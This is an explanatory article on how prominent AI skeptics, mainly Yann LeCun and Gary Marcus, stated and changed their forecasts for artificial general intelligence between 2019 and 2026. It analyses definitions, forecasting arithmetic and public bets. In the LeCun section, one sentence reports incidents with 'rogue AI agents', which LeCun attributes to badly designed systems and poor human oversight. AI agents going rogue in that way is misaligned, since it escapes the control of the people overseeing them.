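# How prominent AI skeptics changed their stated dates for AGI, 2019 to 2026

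## What counts as a stated date for AGI, and when has it changed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with flexible, general ability comparable to a human's. Nobody knows when it will come, and experts disagree about how to recognise it. Researchers, executives and commentators have still put dates on it for decades in papers, interviews, blog posts and public bets. Since about 2020, most of those dates have moved closer. In a review for the RAND Corporation, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found the same movement in surveys of AI researchers, prediction markets and models based on computing power.

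Some of the people whose dates moved had made their names by doubting that AGI was near. Their forecasts are worth following separately. Listeners can discount a short date from the head of an AI company because, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, such people are selected for optimism and have money to raise. A skeptic who brings a date forward is giving ground. (Skeptics also have reputations to protect, so they may be slow to say that they have moved.)

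One group of skeptics publicly criticizes deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, in which large neural networks are trained on data. Yann LeCun helped invent the method and mainly doubts that language models can lead to human-level AI. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, and Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory. The other group consists of researchers known for predicting that AGI will arrive late: Ajeya Cotra, who built an influential forecasting model for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020; Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both formerly of the research group Epoch AI; and the economist Robin Hanson. The critics mostly argue about whether a method can work, and mention dates in passing. Several of the forecasters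 publish probabilities, so it is much easier to tell when they have changed their minds.

### What the date refers to

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, not knowing that Mark Gubrud had already used it. People have never agreed on what it means. LeCun avoids it and prefers "human-level AI" because he considers human intelligence specialised.

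Definitions of AGI differ first in how capable the machine has to be. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each and test each one separately. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with both scoring zero on storing new long-term memories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a higher bar with "Exceptional AGI", which it defines as a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Other forecasters require a machine to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A machine could match a well-educated adult years before it matched the best experts, so one forecaster could give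 a different date for each definition without contradiction.

Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it must include physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills, while the long-running AGI question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, includes robotics. 80,000 Hours criticises the Metaculus definition as too strict, because robots lag behind software and could delay the AGI date even after AI can do most remote work. It also considers the definition too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

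A third difference is which event the date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely and from when it visibly affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing took two to four decades to follow electrification, though software spreads faster than dynamos did. Cotra's 2020 model defines its target, *transformative AI*, by its economic effect, as AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

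The best measurement of how much wording matters comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others forecast when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The 69-year gap surprised Grace and colleagues, because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. They suggest that it may be a framing effect, or that people who think about occupations picture physical work or employers adopting the machines, despite instructions to consider only feasibility.

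The format of the question also affected the answers. Respondents who named the year by which they would give a 50% chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate. A skeptic who answers a differently worded question can therefore appear to move by decades without having changed their mind.

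Definitions also change when other people repeat them. In one passage, Sarma and colleagues describe the survey's "every task" question with the phrase "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which comes from an older survey and sets a much lower bar. 80,000 Hours writes "better or more cheaply" where the survey has "better and more cheaply". These small errors by careful reviewers are a good reason to take a date only from the speaker's own words.

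Under some definitions of AGI, the date has already passed. In early 2026 four academics argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this claim depends on redefining AGI as success on benchmarks. They use the older definition of an agent that can achieve goals across a broad range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. Their point about the word's history is fair. But because Marcus uses the older definition, evidence that convinces others that AGI has arrived need not change his date.

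### The releases that divide the period

People often cite three developments when they explain a new date. One is OpenAI's GPT-3, a large language model (LLM), which is a neural network that learns to predict text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced it in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, against 1.5 billion for its predecessor, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Participants in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. If they were right about the cause, a forecaster might be able to estimate a date for AGI from the growth of computing power. Most of the critics thought that AGI needed ideas nobody yet had, and extrapolating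 a trend can't predict when those will come.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. OpenAI (2022) described it as a conversational "sibling" of an existing model and made it free to use. It reached 100 million users within two months. Many people who had never tried a language model formed their first view of the technology from it.

*Reasoning models*, which learn to work through a problem at length before they answer, first became public with o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard American mathematics exam with one attempt at each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI previewed a successor, o3, in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, Chollet's benchmark, and 87.5% with far more computing, while GPT-4o had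 scored 5%. Language models had done poorly on ARC-AGI for years, so this result was harder for critics to dismiss than a good exam score.

### The forms a statement takes

A single named year is often ambiguous. "AGI in 2035" might mean the year the speaker thinks most likely (the mode), or the year by which the speaker thinks the chance of AGI reaches 50% (the *median date*). The median is usually later than the mode because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take a century, which gives most such forecasts a long tail of late dates.

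More often people give a *lead time*, such as "ten years away". The *implied date* is the year of the statement plus the lead time. It is imprecise because people like round numbers, and because someone who says "within ten years" commits to an earlier arrival than someone who says "in about ten years" or "at least ten years".

Forecasters tend to give medians, sometimes with a probability curve. In the November 2023 discussion *AI Timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for the automation of 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. The implied dates are 2027, 2036 and 2063. The gaps between these dates reflect disagreement about the future, since all three were answering the same question.

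A median deserves less trust when someone else has calculated it from a different number. Kokotajlo's 2018 forecast was a 30% chance of AGI by 2040, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* converts it, with a "maybe", into a median of 2070. If Kokotajlo had thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each year until it came, the same 30% would give a median of 2061. The nine-year difference comes entirely from a guess about how the forecast spread its probability over time.

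A *bound* gives a limit without a best guess. Someone who says "not by 2029" could expect AGI in 2031 or in 2150. Critics have good reason to like bounds, which commit them only to what they feel sure of. But you can tell very little from a series of bounds about how someone's best guess has changed. A critic who says "not by 2029" in 2022 and "not by 2032" in 2026 may now expect AGI later than before, or may have brought a best guess forward from 2100 to 2040.

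A bet puts money behind a prediction and may specify how to settle it. When Elon Musk suggested in 2022 that AGI might come before 2029, Marcus offered to bet against it and listed five tasks, from understanding an unfamiliar novel to working as a cook. Musk would win if AI could do three of them in time. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covers forecasting, remarked that people have to reinvent the definition of AGI whenever the topic comes up. Marcus at least wrote one down. But a bet tells us little about when the bettor expects AGI. Someone who takes even odds against AGI by 2029 purely to make money must put the chance below 50%, so their median date could be any year after 2029.

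Finally, many people decline to name a date. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a 2026 tracker of repeated forecasts, notes that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions and seldom revise the ones they do make. Counting a refusal as a late date would be a mistake. Phrases such as "a long way off" are little more useful than a refusal. A passage from the book *Superforecasting*, which a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten, explains that the speaker and audience share a rough idea of the time frame at first, but memories fade, and years later nobody can settle what the forecast meant.

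### The arithmetic of waiting

If a critic says AGI is "ten years away" in 2019 and again in 2026, the lead time has not changed, but the implied date has moved from 2029 to 2036. People usually mock such predictions, and past forecasts give them some reason to. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of old predictions, based on a small dataset, in which people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked.

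A forecaster can also repeat the same lead time and be consistent. If the chance of AGI arriving, given that it has not arrived yet, has the same rate λ every year, the probability that AGI is still absent after *t* years is e^(−λt). This falls to one half at *t* = ln 2 / λ, the median lead time, which does not depend on the starting year. A forecaster with a rate of 6.9% a year will say "ten years" in both 2019 and 2026, and in 2019 would have given a 62% chance that AGI would still be absent in 2026.

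When years pass without AGI, a forecaster's median should move later by an amount that depends on *p*, the probability they had given to AGI arriving in those years. The forecaster has to discard *p* and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they total 1. The new median is the year by which the original forecast gave AGI a (1 + *p*)/2 probability of arriving, instead of 1/2. The table applies this to four forecasters who all gave a median of 2059 in 2019 and have since learned only that AGI has not arrived.

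| Belief in 2019 | Chance given to arrival before 2026 | Median in 2019 | Median in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same chance every year, about 1.7% | 11% | 2059 | 2066 |
| Every year from 2019 to 2099 equally likely | 9% | 2059 | about 2062 |
| Nearly all the probability lies late | 1% | 2059 | 2059 |
| A yearly chance that falls with each failure | 15% | 2059 | 2073 |

In the last row, the yearly chance of AGI falls over time because each failed attempt to build it is a little evidence that the job is hard. Open Philanthropy published a report with a family of rules for calculating this chance, which Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* summarises. The user picks a probability of success for the first year of research, *f*, and a number of "virtual successes", *v*, which controls how fast the estimate responds to failure. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next one is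 1 / (1/*f* + *n*/*v*). With *v* set to 1 and a chance of 1 in 41 in 2019, seven more failed years lower the chance to 1 in 48. The median lead time grows from 40 years to 47 over those seven years, so the median date moves fourteen years later.

An unchanged date can hide a shortened timeline. Suppose someone said 2059 in 2019 and still says 2059 in 2026. If they believe AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, their estimate of that chance must have risen from about 1.7% to 2.1%, an increase of a fifth that the passage of time alone can't explain. If they always thought AGI had almost no chance of arriving in the early years, their forecast hasn't changed. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the person publishes a probability for each year, and most skeptics never have.

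Waiting also affects bounds. Under the constant rate in the table's first row, the chance of AGI before 2029 is 16% as seen from 2019 and 5% as seen from 2026. A skeptic who sounds surer each year that AGI will not arrive before 2029 may be responding only to the shorter time left. Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that good forecasters can often predict the direction of their next revision, contrary to a common view that FutureSearch repeats. Today's probability only has to equal the *average* of tomorrow's possible ones. A forecaster who gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year expects to push the date back a little in almost every year and to see AGI arrive in a rare one, so steady drift in one direction is weak evidence of bad reasoning.

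The arithmetic above accounts only for the passing of time between 2019 and 2026. Forecasters also had GPT-3, ChatGPT and the reasoning models to consider, so the arithmetic is only a baseline for judging their response.

### When a difference is a change

Two dated statements from one person show that the person's forecast changed if both are about the same target, in the same form and under the same conditions. People have made mistakes by ignoring each of these requirements.

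Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in 2023 that a model that seems like a "generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation could be two or three years off. He later wrote that by 2026 or 2027 AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Readers of *The case for AGI by 2030* argued over whether the date had slipped. One pointed out that these are different ideas and could reasonably have different timelines. That seems right, since a chatbot that passes for an educated person is a far smaller achievement than a country of geniuses. The two quotations therefore can't show that either date slipped.

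When the group led by Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts, several newspapers reported a delay by comparing the old modal year, 2027, with new figures based on medians. That comparison overstates the delay by about a year. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario appeared in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, so it moved back by about two and a half years.

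A quoted date can easily lose the condition attached to it. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" before asking about tasks, but not before asking about occupations. They list this difference among the possible reasons for the 69-year gap between the answers. In an interview, the condition may be a passing "if everything goes well" or "if we find the missing ideas", and a headline that omits it presents a best-case date as an unconditional forecast.

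When two statements meet all three criteria, both the lead time and the implied date matter, because the passage of time alone can change one while the other stays the same. An *acknowledged update* is a change of date that the speaker describes as a change of mind. An *unacknowledged shift* is a difference that the speaker does not describe that way. The speaker may have quietly retreated, spoken loosely, or forgotten the earlier number.

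## How did Yann LeCun's estimate move?

Between March 2024 and February 2026, Yann LeCun said that human-level AI was at least ten years away, that it could well come within ten years, and that he might not live to see it. He gives his estimates as years from now or as upper and lower limits, mostly on stage or in interviews, and seldom attaches probabilities to them.

People also tend to merge three separate claims. LeCun holds that LLMs alone will never reach human-level AI. He hopes that a new kind of architecture, which he is trying to build, could start to work in three to five years. He expects human-level AI to come after that, but doesn't say how many years after. His view of LLMs has not changed, and he has continued to put the new architecture about five years away. He shortened his estimate for human-level AI during 2024 and lengthened it again in 2026.

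### The plan behind the dates

LeCun objected to language models before ChatGPT existed. In October 2020, five months after GPT-3 came out, he wrote on Facebook that trying to reach intelligence by scaling up such models was like trying to reach the moon by building planes that fly higher and higher.

He described his own route in a 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", which lays out a design for a machine but no schedule for building it. The design centres on a *world model*, a network that predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. TechCrunch's *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* (2024) gives the example of tidying a room. The system receives video of the dirty room, an objective (a clean room) and guardrails (hurt nobody), then uses the world model to look for a sequence of actions whose predicted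 result satisfies both.

A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's solution is the *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which he explains in *Learning Abstractions*, an interview with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). One network learns to turn its input into an abstract summary that leaves out whatever is unpredictable, and another learns to make predictions about the summary. Similarly, a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature while ignoring the individual molecules.

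Most of LeCun's later lead times are estimates of how long it will take to get this design working. Neither the Facebook post nor the paper gives a year, so they can't show whether GPT-3 changed his estimate.

### From "at least a decade" to "within a decade"

On December 3, 2023, Yann LeCun posted on X that AGI is "clearly not in the next 5 years". He was clarifying his earlier statement to the broadcaster CNBC that AGI would not come any time soon. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had recently predicted AGI within five years, according to DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023), which reproduces LeCun's post with its date. The remark often circulates without that date, as in The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*. It sets only a lower bound, December 2028, on when LeCun expected AGI.

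LeCun gave a longer estimate in March 2024, in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He listed abilities that his design would need, such as a large memory and the capacity to plan at several levels of detail. Getting them all to work together will take "at least a decade and probably much more", he says in the podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, because researchers will run into problems that they can't yet see. He then mocked people who had spent 12 or 15 years announcing that AGI was around the corner, so he evidently meant the estimate to apply to AGI as well as to his own project.

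By October 2024 he sounded more hopeful. In a talk at the Hudson Forum he described the same design and said that it would take years to get "everything here to work, if not a decade". Ten years, his minimum in March, was now the longest time he mentioned for this work. But TechCrunch reports that he also called human-level AI "years to decades" away, a range that includes almost every other estimate he has given. Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* opens with "at least a decade", which again makes ten years the minimum.

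Late in 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI would come "quite possibly within a decade", and that his view did not differ much from that of Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Only weeks earlier, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Simple Model's *AI Boom's Best-Credentialed Skeptic*, he had called talk like Altman's "few thousand days" premature. The two remarks can be reconciled, because LeCun could have thought Altman's figure possible but too early as a best guess. Two or three thousand days is about five and a half to eight years, which fits inside "years, if not a decade".

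LeCun gave his shortest estimate on a Johns Hopkins panel in 2025, when some people were calling OpenAI's o3 a "baby AGI". The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals* reports that he said AGI was not decades away but still several years off. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and the estimate would be considerably different if the reporter left out a "maybe".

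At Davos in January 2025, LeCun said that "if the plan that we're working on succeeds" on schedule, systems of a completely different kind, perhaps with some common sense, would arrive in three to five years, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He did not say that these systems would match humans. About human-level AI, he said only that it would not come within two years.

Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) transcribes a July 2025 conversation in which LeCun again separated reaching human-level AI from being on a good path to it. He said machines that match or surpass people in nearly all domains would come "possibly within the next decade". But the shortest time he could imagine for being on a good path to human-level AI was five years, and he said it could be ten and was probably more. These estimates are consistent only if "possibly" means well below even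 odds. Digital Watch's summary above the transcript gives his answer as human-level AI "within 5-10 years", which turns his minimum for the intermediate step into a forecast for human-level AI itself.

### After Meta

In November 2025 LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he raised about $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, to build world models. His dates for AGI got later, although a founder with investors to please might be expected to bring them forward. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that machines would surpass people across the board "maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine" (French Tech Journal). He was 65, and a man that age can expect to live nearly 20 more years, so he was taking dates after the mid-2040s seriously.

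LeCun was more specific in an April 2026 lecture at Brown University. He said that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path, "but not yet at human intelligence" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He added that the job was almost certainly much harder than people think, because it always had been in 70 years of AI research. In June 2026 he predicted that LLMs would be largely obsolete within five years.

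LeCun gave no year for human-level AI in his reported remarks from October 2026. He said in Seoul that AI would advance gradually in many fields and that no superhuman machine would suddenly appear, according to a Korean news report, *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026). The same month, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he was unworried by a run of incidents with rogue AI agents. He blamed the incidents on badly designed systems and poor human oversight, an explanation consistent with either an early or a late date for human-level AI.

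The table lists the statements that contain some indication of time.

| When | What he was dating | What he said about the time | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | AGI | Clearly not in the next five years | Not before December 2028 |
| March 2024 | His whole design working | At least ten years, probably much more | 2034 at the earliest |
| October 2024 | His whole design working | Years, if not a decade | Up to about 2034 |
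| October 2024 | Human-level AI | Years to decades | Almost any |
| Late 2024 | Human-level AI | Quite possibly within ten years | Quite possibly by 2034 |
| January 2025 | A new kind of system with some common sense | Three to five years if the plan succeeds | 2028 to 2030 |
| 2025 | AGI | Several years (paraphrase) | Unclear |
| July 2025 | Machines that match people in nearly all domains | Possibly within ten years | Possibly by 2035 |
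| July 2025 | Being on a good path to human-level AI | At least five years, probably more than ten | 2030 at the earliest |
| February 2026 | Machines that surpass people across the board | Possibly not in his lifetime | Possibly after the mid-2040s |
| April 2026 | Being on a good path to human-level AI | Five years at the very best | 2031 at best |
| June 2026 | LLMs largely obsolete | Within five years | By mid-2031 |

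### Language models alone

LeCun has been consistent about LLMs. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024) reported in April 2024 that he thought they would never reach human-level intelligence. He repeated this at Davos in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and at Brown that April he called the industry's bet on LLMs "complete BS". He does think they are useful. In July 2025 he complained that people had shortened his view to "LLMs are a dead end", when he meant a dead end for reaching human-level AI.

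LeCun's favourite argument compares the data in text with the data a child takes in by sight. At Davos in 2025 he said that a large model trains on up to 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of about three bytes each. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, which also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun concludes that no system can reach human level by learning from text alone.

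The sums are right, but they don't prove much. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, whereas text condenses what people have already worked out, so equal numbers of bytes need not hold equal amounts of useful information. The argument is also weaker against models that learn from images and video as well as text. Developers have tried cutting video into small squares and feeding them to a large model as if they were words, but LeCun says in LeCun and Manyika that this doesn't work very well, because the model still has to predict details that nobody could know.

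It is also debatable what would prove LeCun wrong. In July 2025 he said that something would eventually reach human level, but that by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". In LeCun and Manyika he already describes systems that generate many candidate answers and use another network to pick the best as "no longer pure LLMs". If a descendant of today's reasoning models reached human-level AI, LeCun could say that it wasn't an LLM, and his critics could fairly accuse him of changing the label to avoid being wrong. However, he has said that an intelligent machine should search for its answers, and do so in an abstract representation instead of in words. A machine that reached human level while still reasoning in words would therefore refute him.

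LeCun's opinion of what current systems can do may have softened slightly. At Davos in 2025 he said that LLMs could not reason or make complex plans, and he compared attempts to add these abilities to bolting on "warts". In Seoul in October 2026 he said that AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. These are big exceptions, because reasoning models have improved most in those fields. He did not give an earlier date for AGI when he made them.

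### A new architecture, still five years away

LeCun's estimate of how long his alternative will take did not shrink over fifteen months. In January 2025 he hoped for a new kind of system between 2028 and 2030. In July 2025 the earliest he could imagine being on a good path was July 2030, and in April 2026 his best case was the spring of 2031. These milestones may differ slightly, because a laboratory could have a promising system for some time before anyone was convinced it led to human-level AI.

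His forecast for the end of LLMs slipped in the same way. At Davos in January 2025 he gave them a "shelf life" of three to five years, after which nobody in their right mind would use one as the central part of an AI system. In June 2026 he again gave them up to five years. His outer deadline had moved 17 months, from January 2030 to mid-2031, the same length of time that had passed between the two forecasts.

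An estimate that stays the same number of years away makes more sense for someone waiting for a lucky discovery than for someone with a plan and a timetable, because each year of planned work should leave less to do. LeCun changed employers and started a company in the meantime, which probably delayed his work. He also says researchers in this field always meet unforeseen obstacles, but if he expects them, his timetable should already allow for them.

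Success with the new architecture would not be the same as human-level AI. LeCun calls his nearer goal *advanced machine intelligence*, a phrase Meta had adopted by October 2024, according to *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024). In LeCun and Manyika, he defines it as the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, though not necessarily at the human level. Human-level AI would have *all* the capabilities of humans. He told Fridman that he expected machines about as smart as a cat or a parrot first, and then gradual progress.

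LeCun gives no figure for how long it would take to get from cat-level to human-level AI, although his date for human-level AI depends on it. He also sets a demanding standard for human level. His examples of what AI still can't do include clearing a dinner table, which a ten-year-old can do, and learning to drive in about 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can. AI could do most office work and still fall short of that standard.

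### Did he shorten his estimate without saying so?

Critics can compare two of Yann LeCun's statements from 2024 to argue that he shortened his estimate. In March he said human-level AI would take at least ten years and "probably much more", which ruled out anything before March 2034. Late in the year he said "quite possibly within a decade", which covers the period up to late 2034. If he meant the same target both times, he could believe both statements only if he thought human-level AI would quite possibly arrive during a particular nine months or so of 2034. That is hard to square with "probably much more", so he had shortened his estimate. In TechCrunch's account of the October talk, where the change first appears, he gives the shorter figure without mentioning the longer one.

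LeCun made many of his dates, but not all, conditional on his own research plan. He told Fridman how long his own design would take to work, and he was describing the same design at the Hudson Forum. At Davos he stated the condition with an explicit "if". He attached no such condition to his five-year bound in December 2023 or to his remark in New Delhi about his own lifetime.

The reply also doesn't explain the change. The March and October figures concern the same plan, so a condition that applies to both can't account for the difference. Either LeCun became more confident in the plan over those seven months, or he was speaking loosely on one or both occasions. His more optimistic period began a month after the release of o1, the first public reasoning model, but he didn't attribute his optimism to LLMs.

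LeCun's estimates assume that his plan works, so they make poor forecasts of AGI. Suppose he thought the plan had a 40% chance of working and would take ten years if it did. Ignoring the chance that someone else got there first, he would give human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and his median date would be later, perhaps by decades. To turn his estimates into a median, you would need to know how likely he thinks the plan is to succeed and how soon he expects others to succeed if it fails.

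LeCun's change in 2024 was therefore an unacknowledged shift, but it was small given how vague his figures were, and he had reversed it by early 2026. His estimate now also differs from Hassabis's. Hassabis said in January 2026 that human-level AGI was five to ten years away, according to Fortune, and later told Google's developer conference that it was possible within five, according to The Decoder. At Brown, LeCun ruled out human-level AI within five years even if everything went well. His remark about agreeing with Altman and Hassabis reflects his opinion in 2024, so it doesn't show that he agrees with them now.

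LeCun has said that people should be skeptical of anyone, himself included, who claims to have found the secret to AGI and promises to deliver it in ten years. He is harsher about small teams that work in secret and promise AGI within a few years, because he thinks solving the problem will take the whole scientific community. His warning is a good reason to read "quite possibly within a decade" as a hope for his own research, and to leave it out of any list of predicted dates for AGI.

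## What has Gary Marcus said about when AGI will come?

Gary Marcus thinks AGI will quite possibly arrive this century but probably not this decade. He has said little about the years in between. Most of the specific years he mentions come from optimists' predictions, which he says are too early, often with an offer to bet.

### "At some point"

In 2019 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *Rebooting AI*, which argued that AI still lacked common sense and a deeper grasp of meaning. In an interview about the book on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Gary Marcus*), he said that people would build AI with human-level intelligence "at some point". He thought progress was linear, and close to zero in some areas, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil thought it was exponential. That September, Socrates (2019) introduced him in *Gary Marcus on Rebooting AI* as a skeptic about current methods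 who was optimistic that people would eventually succeed.

In 2018, Martin Ford asked 23 AI experts, including Marcus, for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Only Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks answered under their own names (Ford, 2018, *Architects of Intelligence*). If Marcus gave a year, it is in Ford's anonymous list. Marcus's 2019 answer, "at some point," is too vague to show whether GPT-3 changed his mind in 2020.

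### The bet against 2029

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk said on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. The next day Marcus offered to bet him $100,000, at even odds, that it would not arrive by then, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Within a week the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others had raised the stake to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) accused Musk of misleading the public about how far AI still had to go, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk didn't take the bet.

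For the bet, Marcus defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence that is at least about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term, said he was happy with this definition. Musk would win if AI managed three of five tasks "in 2029", so he had until the end of that year. In June 2024 Marcus added a clarification, marked as a later addition, that a single system must do all three. This fits the word "general", but it made the bet harder for Musk to win.

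Marcus doubted that AGI would arrive by 2029 because, he argued, deep learning handles common situations well, where data is plentiful, but handles rare ones badly. He thought AGI would need other techniques too. Researchers would have to invent some of them, combine them all for the first time and get them out of the laboratory. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against 2029, but said only that "7 years might well not be enough" for this work. This argument depends on deep learning being unable to produce AGI alone, but he had other reasons for doubt. He thought nobody had an adequate method for building complex cognitive systems, in which fixing one problem often creates another, and he pointed to Musk's poor record with driverless cars.

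### Seven discoveries at one a decade

Marcus came closest to predicting when AGI would arrive in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, in a written exchange with Grady Booch, a software engineer and IBM fellow. Booch expected AGI to take a few generations. Marcus thought it would come "quite possibly before the end of this century", and challenged Booch to explain why another 75 years would not be enough.

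He accepted that there was a lot left to do and gave a hypothetical example. If AGI needs seven more discoveries and researchers make one every decade, the last arrives after 70 years, in about 2093, and Marcus wins. He did not present seven as an estimate, and in the same exchange he wrote that nobody knows how many new ideas are needed or when they will come.

An example he gave earlier in the exchange lends some support to the rate of one a decade. Oswald Avery worked out in 1944 that genes are made of DNA. Biologists then found its structure in 1953, cracked the genetic code, worked out the basics of how genes are switched on, and by 1983 had a method for copying DNA. Those five landmarks span 39 years, so they came about ten years apart on average.

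But Marcus pointed out that biology had stood still before 1944, while people wrongly believed that genes were made of protein. He thought AI was in a similar position, with most of its money going to LLMs, which he called a detour. He guessed that the field would waste no more than five years before a substantial share of its effort went elsewhere. If the seven decades start only after those five years, the total is 75 years. Another decade to fit the discoveries together, which he called a "huge huge unsolved problem", would push the total past the deadline.

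Discoveries also come at irregular intervals. If they come at random, at an average of one a decade, the chance of at least seven within 75 years is about 62%, and the median date for the seventh is around 2090. "Quite possibly" is a fair description of that case. If they average one every 15 years, the chance falls to 24%. If they average one every five years, seven are almost certain within 75 years, and the median date is about 2056. The example works as a reply to Booch because it shows that even slow progress could be enough, but it can't be used to predict the decade in which AGI will come.

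Two other dates in the exchange could be mistaken for Marcus's forecasts. Booch wrote that Marcus expected AGI "within a few decades", but that is Booch's paraphrase, and it is much sooner than anything Marcus argued for. Marcus himself mentioned January 27, 2062, adding "or whatever it is", to make fun of precise dates. He expects machines to become general gradually, so nobody will be able to name a day like that as the one when AGI arrived.

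### Bets on 2025 and 2027

In April 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet $1 million against it, and that an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Marcus set aside Musk's five-year forecast about the total "sentient compute" of AI, saying he didn't understand it. He had already bet against human-level AGI by 2029, so we learn nothing new about his views from his doubts about a superhuman system by 2025.

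On December 30, 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks if Brundage is right, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks if he is wrong.

In an update to the terms, Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which they say reflect Brundage's confidence. The arithmetic supports them. As an ordinary wager, Marcus's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who thinks AI's chance of success is below 10 in 11, or about 91%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would accept it, as would someone who put it at 80%. Both men also promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the bet only determines who chooses the charity.

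The target also differs from the one in 2022. The list leaves out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. But four of the ten tasks, including writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries, are at the limit of what the most capable people can do. Marcus would win if an AI could do only the other six, which an ordinary adult or an expert can do. He could therefore win even if a machine had met his own 2022 definition of AGI, which requires only ability comparable to a human's.

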